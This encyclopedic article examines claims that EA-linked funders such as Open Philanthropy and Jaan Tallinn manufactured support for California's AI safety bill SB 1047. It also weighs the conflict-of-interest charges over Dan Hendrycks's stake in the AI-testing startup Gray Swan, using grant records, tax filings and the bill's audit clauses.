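# Accusations that support for California's SB 1047 was manufactured by effective-altruist funders

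## The bill, its three sponsors and their funders

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It passed both houses of the state legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Opponents argued that the bill had little real public support and that a few rich donors had paid to make it look popular. They said these donors were tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Opponents also objected that Dan Hendrycks, who leads a research charity whose lobbying arm backed the bill, had a stake in Gray Swan, a company they said stood to profit from it. Supporters rejected both charges.

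State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill and introduced it on February 7, 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, and undergo annual audits. The state attorney general could have enforced these duties in court. Wiener insisted that developers could be sued only if they had skipped their safety evaluation or precautions and a catastrophe had then followed, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024)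 records a vote of 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener complained that the veto message faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs the bill and helps the author draft and promote it. Sponsorship is ordinary and public, and Wiener's office openly named the three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. How much of the text the sponsors wrote is disputed.

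Tax law affects what the public can learn about a sponsor's funding. A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation in the federal tax code, can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without those limits, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Advocacy groups often run one of each. Neither has to publish its donors' names, so most of what outsiders know comes from the donors themselves. Foundations list their grants in their tax returns, and some funders publish theirs voluntarily.

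Astroturfing means making a campaign that a few people organise or pay for look like spontaneous support from many, usually by hiding who is behind it. Patron funding is money from foundations or rich donors that keeps an advocacy group going without dues-paying members, and it may be fully disclosed. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the political scientist Jack Walker argued that many American citizen groups survive because of patrons. Their leaders had found money outside the membership, whereas older theory expected them to attract large numbers of paying members. A large grant is therefore evidence that a group has a patron, but showing astroturfing requires further evidence, such as a concealed payer or supporters who do not exist.

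Part of the effective altruism (EA) movement gives priority to the risk of human extinction from AI, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of work on that risk. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The other funder who comes up repeatedly is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends recipients. The EA label fits Tallinn a little more loosely, but it is still reasonable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement for the second half of that year includes $405,000 of his money for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Critics of the bill also counted him as part of EA. When a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters, some of them backed by Tallinn, circulated in 2024, Garry Tan, head of the startup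 incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things", as Goldman reported.

### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity in San Francisco. He is also the unpaid president of a separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047. CAIS itself did not sponsor the bill. The two are easily confused, and which of them received the money matters a lot to the accusations.

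The Open Philanthropy grants on record went to the charity. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records the first, $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists two more from early 2023. Its *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records $1,433,000 in February for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records $4,025,729 in April. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) records a fourth grant of $1,866,559. The four total $12,485,288, so the usual figure of roughly $10 million is too low for the whole series. That figure would fit the first three grants, which total about $10.6 million, or the $9,185,729 from Good Ventures that Grantable's *Center for AI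 Safety Inc* compiles from tax filings, which exactly equals the two general-support grants.

The timing of Open Philanthropy's last grant to CAIS supports both sides' arguments a little. Open Philanthropy awarded it about four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and called it an "exit grant", the end of its support. But the grant was meant to cover approximately one year of operations, which included almost the whole life of SB 1047, so Open Philanthropy was in effect still helping to fund CAIS while the legislature debated the bill.

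Grantable also lists $2,505,740 to CAIS from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023 and 2024. Community foundations hold funds on behalf of individual donors, so the original donors can't be identified from that entry, and the money could overlap with grants already counted. Another $333,333 came in 2024 from the foundation of OpenAI, one of the developers the bill was meant to regulate. Tallinn's late-2023 round gave CAIS $893,000, plus $16,154 through a parallel programme, and his 2024 grants were larger.

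The Center for AI Safety Action Fund formed in July 2023. Its tax return for that year, in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, shows $718,870 in contributions and nothing from membership dues. In 2024, contributions rose to $3,532,366, according to the return republished by Siviq, a site that collects nonprofit filings. That return lists co-sponsoring SB 1047 among the year's activities. It also shows four employees, no members, and total spending of about $2.4 million, including $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists. The Action Fund promotes both federal and state policy, so some of the lobbying money may have gone to work outside California.

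The Action Fund's contributions seem to have come mostly from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $600,000 grant to the Action Fund in its late-2023 round. If the money arrived before the end of the year, it made up more than four fifths of the organisation's 2023 income. For 2024, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists another $1,000,000 from Tallinn. The committee does not take applications but seeks out and approaches groups that suit its priorities. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a further $1,621,000, of which $1,120,000 appears to have been an advance. A six-person panel recommended nearly all of the $1,621,000. The panel included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity.

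Tallinn's grants make up about three quarters of the contributions on the Action Fund's tax returns for its first two years, or a little under two thirds if only the advance from the last round arrived by the end of 2024. All of these grants were for general support, with no mention of SB 1047. The public listings for 2024 don't give months, so some of the money may well have arrived after the veto.

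That leaves roughly $1 million or more with no public source. The 2024 return doesn't show whether any of it came from Open Philanthropy, because it withholds every contributor's name, as the law allows. The 2023 return reports zero from "related organizations", but this is weak evidence against a transfer from CAIS. The Action Fund said in its 2024 return that it was not related to any other entity, and if it took the same view in 2023, it would have reported money from CAIS under ordinary contributions.

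### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur founded the nonprofit Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020 and built it into a youth movement on AI policy. Of the three sponsors, Encode is the clearest example of the difference between being funded by billionaires and being funded by effective altruists. In 2023 Revanur named the Omidyar Network as its primary source of money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's billionaire founder Pierre Omidyar, has long given to a range of causes in technology and democracy. Nothing in Encode's record shows that its money came from effective altruists.

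Tax documents for 2024 show that Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the wider Omidyar group, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, run by the Democratic donors Liz Simons and Mark Heising. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, presents all this as evidence that Encode belongs to the political left. This complaint is somewhat at odds with the one SB 1047's opponents made in 2024.

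Encode Justice had some money from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $50,000 for it in the second half of 2024, with the March On Foundation as the receiving charity. The main panel, which had put $1,508,000 towards the Action Fund, put nothing towards Encode. The $50,000 came from one of the smaller panels and from an average across all the recommenders. The EA link is therefore real but small, and most or all of that money probably came too late to pay for much of the campaign.

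Encode's later connections are closer. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that by 2026 Encode was lobbying for AI bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee alongside the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. An alliance in 2026 is poor evidence about who paid for a campaign in 2024, but it explains why people now tend to see the groups as one network.

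### Economic Security California Action

The third sponsor is the California branch of Economic Security Project Action, the lobbying arm of a group best known for its work on guaranteed income. Its funding is the least documented of the three. Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* reports that the Omidyar Network counts Economic Security Project Action among its grantees, but gives no amount. The article puts the network's California spending at more than $10 million over "the past 18-plus months". It dates from 2025, so that period reaches back into 2024, and the grant could have come before or after the veto.

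No grant from Open Philanthropy or Tallinn to this sponsor has surfaced, but its funding has still drawn criticism. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Omidyar's strategy was to fund several nonprofits that together make "kind of an echo chamber". His criticism of Omidyar is similar to the accusation against the EA funders.

The totals below cover awards made by the end of 2024, except where the date is unknown. CAIS was not a sponsor, but it is in the table because of its ties to the Action Fund.

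| Organisation | Legal form | Known funders | EA link | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy, $12.5 million (2022–2023); Tallinn, about $3.4 million (2023–2024) | Strong | Donors behind the community foundation's $2.5 million |
| Action Fund | Lobbying nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Tallinn, $3.2 million (2023–2024) | Strong, through Tallinn and CAIS | Source of at least $1 million |
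| Encode Justice | Nonprofit | Omidyar Network (main funder in 2023); Hopelab, $125,000, and Heising-Simons, $100,000 (2024 filings); Tallinn, $50,000 (late 2024) | Small | Size of the Omidyar Network's support in 2023 |
| Economic Security California Action | Branch of a lobbying nonprofit | Omidyar Network, to the parent group (date unknown) | None known | Amounts, dates and other donors |

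## The claim that funders created the support, and the supporters' answer

The accusation predates SB 1047. In October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. "It's all kind of hidden," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it had taken no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. The article was about Washington and mentioned CAIS only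 briefly, for a $5.2 million grant. But by the time CAIS's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, critics could already attribute such advocacy to Open Philanthropy's funding.

Dean Ball made the fullest version of the accusation in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay that the technology site Pirate Wires published in August 2024, shortly before the Assembly vote. Ball asked why an ambitious politician would side with a small group of advocates against so many of his own constituents. Hundreds of academics, most of the startup founders who had spoken up, the venture capital firms, the big technology companies and several senior Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, yet Wiener kept calling it a light-touch measure that most Californians supported.

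Part of Ball's answer was that California's legislators see themselves as the country's technology regulators, because Congress won't act. He also argued that when ChatGPT made AI policy urgent, people from the EA movement ran almost all the groups working on it, so legislators listened to them "because they were the only ones who showed up". In his account, CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, then drafted the bill "in all but name". Wiener had also known these funders for years through housing policy. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more building. By Ball's count, it had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored SB 10, a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021.

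Brian Chau was blunter, writing in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that "Doomer billionaires" were "paying the salaries" of CAIS. In a passage for the magazine Reason, which he reprinted in From the New World, he named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, as backers of the AI safety movement. Bankman-Fried is a weak example of a funder behind SB 1047, since FTX collapsed in November 2022, well over a year before the bill. Garry Tan made a similar accusation with the sneer "EA just doing EA things," but offered little argument for it.

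There are at least four claims mixed together here, and some could be true while others are false:

- The sponsors depended on money from EA funders.
- A group living on that money wrote the bill.
- The funders or the sponsors hid the funding.
- The bill had no real support outside the funded network.

Ball makes some of these accusations, but he worked from published figures and never argued that anyone had concealed the grants. The suspicion of concealment comes from the people Politico quoted and from the idea of astroturfing, which implies hidden sponsorship.

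### Dependence on the money

The Action Fund did depend on money linked to EA, since Tallinn seems to have supplied most of its income. Ball and Chau instead pointed to CAIS, which was not the sponsor. This is a smaller mistake than it sounds, because money that built up CAIS also indirectly helped the Action Fund, its lobbying arm.

The claim mostly fails for the other two sponsors, since neither is known to have relied on EA money. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, joked in his Astral Codex Ten account of the campaign that the parent group of Economic Security California Action "isn't part of our conspiracy".

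Levine had already told Politico that it was "misguided" to think Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. Moskovitz, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. His promise addresses a charge of greed, but not Ball's main complaint. Ball thought these people were sincere but insular, and that their network of nonprofits had given a small group far more say than it deserved.

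The housing connection adds little to the accusation, because those grants went to a housing group and, by Ball's own account, Wiener had championed the cause since at least 2018. Shared acquaintances may have got AI safety people a meeting sooner. Ball went further and argued that the long relationship explains why Wiener's stance on AI "is the same as EA's", which overstates how closely Wiener and EA agreed.

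### Who wrote the bill

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the drafting several times, and each time he said that Wiener had started it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024, Calvin said that Wiener got interested by talking to people in San Francisco who were thinking about AI risk. Wiener then put out an intent bill, a placeholder that sets out aims without detailed rules, and looked for organisations to help turn it into legislation. He contacted the three sponsors, and they put "additional technical meat on the bones".

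In a July 2024 Pirate Wires article, Brandon Gorrell quoted an earlier interview in which Calvin said the sponsors gave technical advice but "ultimately Wiener and his staff made the final call". But Gorrell concluded that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Ball used the same phrase a month later and referred readers to Pirate Wires for the details, so the two articles are one piece of evidence. Neither article includes a draft or email showing who wrote which clause.

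Pirate Wires also had to correct its sequence of events. Calvin told the site that the Action Fund came into being after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The editors later clarified that Wiener contacted CAIS, which set up the Action Fund, and that Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. The Action Fund formed in July 2023, and Wiener published his outline in September. If he contacted the sponsors only after the outline, as Calvin told 80,000 Hours, he can't also have raised co-sponsorship before the Action Fund existed. Informal talks followed by a formal request would explain the discrepancy. Calvin also worked for a sponsor, and a sponsor would rather say that the legislator came to them.

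Wiener's September outline is firmer evidence, because it was public five months before the bill. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that he had released it to get early feedback, and that Y Combinator was among the first groups he approached in 2023. (The other addressee, a16z, is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.)

Alexander starts the story earlier and concedes more. Someone asked an ex-girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator, and a few months later she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart. For most of the rest, Alexander relied on anonymous people in the pro-bill camp. He wrote that the bill owed "much of its specifics and support" to its sponsors. Wiener gave a compatible account to Kelsey Piper (2024) of Vox, saying the ideas began to form at salons and dinners he held with AI people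 in early 2023. So people worried about AI risk probably did reach Wiener before there was a bill, but they did it by talking to him.

The best evidence that Wiener kept control is that he rejected stronger measures. At a town hall, he said that advocacy groups had pressed him to require companies to get a licence before training very large models, and that he had refused, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He told Piper that he had also turned down strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Calvin acknowledged that many people in the AI safety community wanted stronger measures of this kind.

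The bill also included other people's ideas. CalCompute, a public computing cluster, came from Economic Security's wish list, according to Alexander. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that the expanded whistleblower protections followed an Assembly committee's recommendation. Anthropic asked for a long list of amendments in the summer of 2024, and Calvin thought it got "a good fraction" of them. Outright opponents got less of what they wanted. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told Goldman that he had spoken to Wiener and that the changes didn't address his concerns.

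The Action Fund and its allies probably wrote much of the technical core, while Wiener decided what stayed. The phrase "in all but name" goes further than that. But a legislator can reject a group's most ambitious demands and still accept most of its framework, and Ball was right that the bill's basic structure survived all the amendments.

Wiener answered the accusation by describing his process and beliefs. The July letter called the bill the product of "hundreds of conversations" with supporters and critics. On the Lawfare podcast, in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), he said that he had texted the outline to people he expected to object, and added, "I'm not a doomer." He came closest to a direct reply in the interview with Piper, where he brought up opponents who said that "anyone focused on safety is part of a cult"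 and dismissed the idea as obviously untrue. He did not address who paid the sponsors in any of these statements.

### Whether anyone hid the funding

Senator Scott Wiener's office was open about the sponsors, Open Philanthropy published its grants to CAIS, and Politico reported the largest of them before the bill existed. Gorrell could tell that the Action Fund had paid for a web page urging people to contact their legislators. Critics in the summer of 2024 could easily find out about the EA connection, so the support is hard to describe as astroturfing in the strict sense.

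A milder complaint, that the funding wasn't fully disclosed, still stands. Part of the Action Fund's income has no publicly known source, and listing grants in a database isn't the same as telling people about them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made this point to Politico about the Washington fellows. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby supplying foreign policy experts to congressional offices through a separate foundation. The SB 1047 campaign falls short of that standard because Wiener's publicity named three sponsors but no donors, though most lobbying campaigns would fall short too.

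### Support outside the funded network

Ball wrote that "almost all other relevant parties" outside the EA community opposed the bill. This was roughly right for the technology industry, where Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it and more than 130 startup founders signed Y Combinator's letter against it. The broader claim depends on who counts as relevant. Calvin's list of supporters included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU, one of the largest unions in the country), the Latino Community Foundation, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and two startups, Imbue and Notion. Ball might have answered that the startups supporting the bill were often close to EA, but that would be harder to say of the SEIU.

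Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, also endorsed the bill. Hinton said it took "a very sensible approach", in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office circulated. Both had signed CAIS's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so their support doesn't show that the bill appealed to people without that worry. But they had made their names in AI long before anyone funded lobbying about it. Ball himself wrote that they "lend credibility" to the movement, which implies that their credibility didn't come from it.

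Elon Musk is a more awkward case. He endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly vote, although it would probably have covered his own company, xAI. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the endorsement came days after Musk spoke with Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for at least a decade and didn't need anyone's grant, so his endorsement was real, even if a sponsor's leader helped obtain it.

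Some support came from current and former employees of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year and publicly accused it of recklessness, told The Markup that he favoured the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. He thinks AI could lead to human extinction, so his outlook is closer to the sponsors' than a union official's would be. Lovely quoted an unnamed researcher at a leading AI company who wrote that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad".

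Ball made his best point about the breadth of the bill's support after the veto, in a passage that Alexander quoted. Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA late in the campaign. Ball wrote that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some even dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI. Alexander largely agreed about the union's letter to the governor, which gave him the impression that the union would support almost any bill against AI, but he thought a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. He also mentioned that Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the bill's allies in show business, was a long-time effective altruist.

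If Ball is right, the actors' signatures are weak evidence that Californians shared the sponsors' fears. They are also evidence against the claim that no real support existed, because the actors had their own reasons to want AI companies regulated. Finding such people and asking them to sign is ordinary organising, and Y Combinator did the same with its founders.

The votes in the legislature also suggest that funders didn't create the support alone. The Senate's near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence because it came in May, before the opposition had reached full strength. Ball would discount all the votes because he sees California as a one-party state where legislators face little ideological competition. But the Assembly passed the bill by about three to one in late August, after Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had all opposed it. Lobbying by a group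 with four employees can help to win such a vote, but can't be the only reason for it.

So the claim is false as critics usually put it. It seems that the network did much of the recruiting, and that some of the allies it found cared more about jobs or corporate power than about extinction.

### Industry money on the other side

Supporters countered that the bill's opponents had financial ties to the tech industry. On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely looked up the 20 largest career contributors to each of the first three signatories, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Leading AI companies and investors, and their employees, had given the three more than $2.7 million. Another $1.5 million came from software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill. This $4.2 million was nearly half of what these top contributors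 had given, and almost $1 million of it came from Google. Lovely also reported that Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to press for a veto. Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Both firms presented themselves as the voice of small startups, but both had invested in OpenAI. Pelosi cited an op-ed against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Neither the op-ed nor the members' statements mentioned this, according to an article that Alexander quoted.

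The tally is less damning than it looks because it covers whole careers and includes gifts from individual employees, and because all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters and donors work in technology. Lovely is also a partisan in this dispute, since Alexander describes him as an effective altruist.

Even if entirely true, the countercharge doesn't refute the original one, because who paid for Lofgren's campaigns has no bearing on who paid for the Action Fund or who drafted the bill. It does undermine the critics' contrast between a bought campaign for the bill and a natural reaction against it. It also makes it harder to dismiss the sponsors' arguments because of their funding, since the same reasoning would dismiss a good part of the opposition. However, many of the industry's donors stood to lose income under the bill, while Tallinn and Moskovitz seem to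 have acted mainly on a belief about AI. Whether that makes them more trustworthy depends a lot on what one thinks of the belief.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Much the same argument was made after SB 1047 failed, but about different suspected funders. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it in 2025. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the opposition had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". The company asked for messages about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and asked Encode about its support for SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't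 seem great".

By September 2026 the Trump administration was also criticising effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) applied the 2024 method to an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies. It traced two nonprofits that had helped with the letter, one of them Encode, to EA through their funders and staff. These links help show who organised the letter but, as with the actors, are very little evidence of why the employees signed it.

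In October 2026, Public First Action, an advocacy group with substantial funding from Anthropic, put another $3 million behind Wiener's campaign for Pelosi's seat in Congress, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Critics can connect this money to the older network because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

The donations are weak evidence about 2024. Anthropic didn't sponsor the bill. It asked for major changes, and in the end wrote only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Interest groups routinely give to politicians whose record they like, so one would expect these donations whether or not the donors had anything to do with SB 1047. For the money to explain the bill, Wiener would have needed some reason in 2024 to expect it. But at the time, Ball couldn't see why a man who wanted to represent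 San Francisco in Congress would alienate the technology industry.

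## Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models, while he was campaigning for SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Critics said he stood to gain personally because the bill would bring the company customers. Dean Ball thought the bill's backers had far too much influence, but he didn't accuse them of trying to get rich from it.

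### From the hearing to the divestment

Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2, 2024. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), shows that Wiener introduced him as the director of CAIS and Hendrycks told the members that its "sister organization", the Action Fund, was a co-sponsor. He described some of his research, including a test related to weapons of mass destruction that he had created with the data company Scale AI. He also said that clear requirements for safety testing would give companies "powerful incentives" to prioritise safety.

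Hendrycks didn't mention Gray Swan, which hadn't yet launched publicly. The rules the chair read at the start of the hearing included no request for witnesses to disclose their financial interests. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who testified against the bill, did name four companies he had co-founded, three of which sold AI in some form, though he seems to have offered them as credentials.

Gray Swan launched on July 16 with two products. Shade attacks a model automatically to find its weaknesses, and Cygnet is a language model built to resist such attacks. The company's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Critics noticed his role, and by the next day he was answering them on X. He wrote that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits in the bill, and that as an adviser he had no part in any such work.

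In an article published on July 19 (Pirate Wires, 2024), Brandon Gorrell called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He objected that a co-founder was calling himself an adviser, and that having no plan to sell audits didn't rule out selling them later.

Six days later, on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) said that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", that it had no position on SB 1047, and that its business model didn't depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

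### How the bill could have made money for Gray Swan

The argument in Pirate Wires runs roughly as follows:

1. SB 1047 would make developers of the largest models test them for dangerous capabilities and hire outside auditors.
2. The developers would need test results for their safety plans, and the auditors would need data to check.
3. Developers would buy tools to produce those results.
4. Gray Swan sold such tools, and one of its co-founders led the organisation whose lobbying arm had helped draft the bill.

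Gorrell added that if Gray Swan's tools came to define good practice, Hendrycks could gain "enormous power over the sector" as well as money.

Much of the dispute was about the audit clause. The version of the bill then in print, amended on July 3, required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2028, for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor's report had to cover the developer's steps to comply, any failures to comply, and the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff had real responsibility for safety.

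Hendrycks compared the audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC. He wrote that the auditors would mostly ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and that "was your testing good enough?" belonged to a different kind of audit. An accounting firm could do much of the first kind by reading documents and interviewing staff, but the second kind needs people who know how to break AI models, which is Gray Swan's speciality.

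The clause mostly supports him, since almost everything it listed for the report was about compliance and internal controls. But his distinction is not as clear as he suggests. The audit covered every requirement in that section of the bill, including a safety plan with tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. An auditor who took that requirement seriously would have had to form some view on whether the tests were good enough.

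Gorrell answered that a firm like PwC would have nothing to audit until Shade or a similar tool had gathered the data. He was right that the test results had to come from somewhere, so Hendrycks's denial about audits didn't answer the accusation about tools. Neither did most of the company's statement. Gray Swan said it would not design its products to satisfy the audit requirements, but a developer could have bought a testing tool for that purpose whatever its designers intended.

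The weak point in Gorrell's argument is the assumption that developers would have needed to buy the tool. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that developers could decide how to carry out their safety plans. They could have written their own tests or used other outside testers, such as METR, a research group that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that all the large AI companies had already promised to do these evaluations. If they were keeping that promise, the bill would have added less demand than it seemed to.

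The bill's $100 million threshold would also have left Gray Swan few customers. At a hearing on June 18, Wiener said that, as far as he knew, models that powerful didn't exist yet, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Gray Swan wanted to sell to developers of every size. It already had a contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, to measure safeguards and offensive cyber capabilities. Gorrell thought this might put the company in a position to sponsor a similar law in Britain. The contract also shows Gray Swan could find customers without a law like SB 1047.

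Even so, the bill would probably have helped companies like Gray Swan a little. The best argument for this, which neither side brought up, is that a developer worried about being sued would have had a good reason to pay for more testing than the auditor asked for. Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider the "quality and rigor" of its risk assessments and whether its safety plan was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models. Hendrycks's point about PwC doesn't apply to demand for this extra testing.

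### Where the audit clause came from

The requirement for mandatory audits came from a legislative committee, which matters because the accusation is more serious if Hendrycks or his colleagues put it in the bill. Until June 2024, the bill only required a new state office to set up an "optional" accreditation scheme for auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making outside audits mandatory, according to its analysis of June 18, and Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing that day.

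This doesn't entirely clear the sponsors. The analysis doesn't identify who suggested the change, and the committee was evidently in contact with the sponsors, since it cited their account of the purpose of another clause's wording. The duty to test models also matters more to Gray Swan's business than the audits do, and testing was always central to the bill. But if the Action Fund had wanted to create a market for audits, it would probably have pushed for a compulsory scheme from the start.

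The clause kept changing after that. The committee's version required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, and the July 3 amendments replaced this with the yearly audit. Pirate Wires had to correct a claim that the state office could designate auditors, which had been roughly true a few weeks earlier. The final bill moved the first audits up from 2028 to January 1, 2026. Any profits would also have come sooner, but Hendrycks had already announced that he was giving up his stake by the time the bill passed.

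### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A person has an actual conflict of interest when their private stake is at odds with a duty they are carrying out. The conflict is potential if something else would have to happen first. An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect, whether or not it exists.

Hendrycks clearly had an apparent conflict of interest, and the company more or less admitted it when explaining the divestment. He also had a potential conflict, since he could profit only if the bill became law, developers sought testing tools from outside companies, and they chose Gray Swan. Each of these conditions was plausible but not certain.

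The case for an actual conflict is much weaker. Nobody has pointed to a clause that Hendrycks shaped to suit the company, or to advice he wouldn't otherwise have given Wiener. He had warned about the dangers of AI well before the launch, and anyone with his views would want the largest models tested. A stricter critic could argue that holding the stake while testifying was enough, because legislators were relying on his judgement and didn't know he might gain from the result. By that standard he had an actual conflict on July 2, though probably a small one.

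After giving up the stake, Hendrycks could no longer profit from it. When he became an adviser to Scale AI that November, he said he held no equity in any of his advisory roles, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Scale AI paid him $12 a year, and Musk's company xAI paid him $1.

The divestment is weaker evidence of his motives while the bill was being drafted. He gave up the shares when the bill looked likely to pass the legislature, which is when someone hoping to profit from it would have wanted to keep them. This is some evidence that money wasn't his main concern. But he also had a tactical reason to divest, because critics were using the stake to attack a bill he cared about. Gray Swan didn't say how large the stake was, when he had acquired it, or whether he would sell it or give it back.

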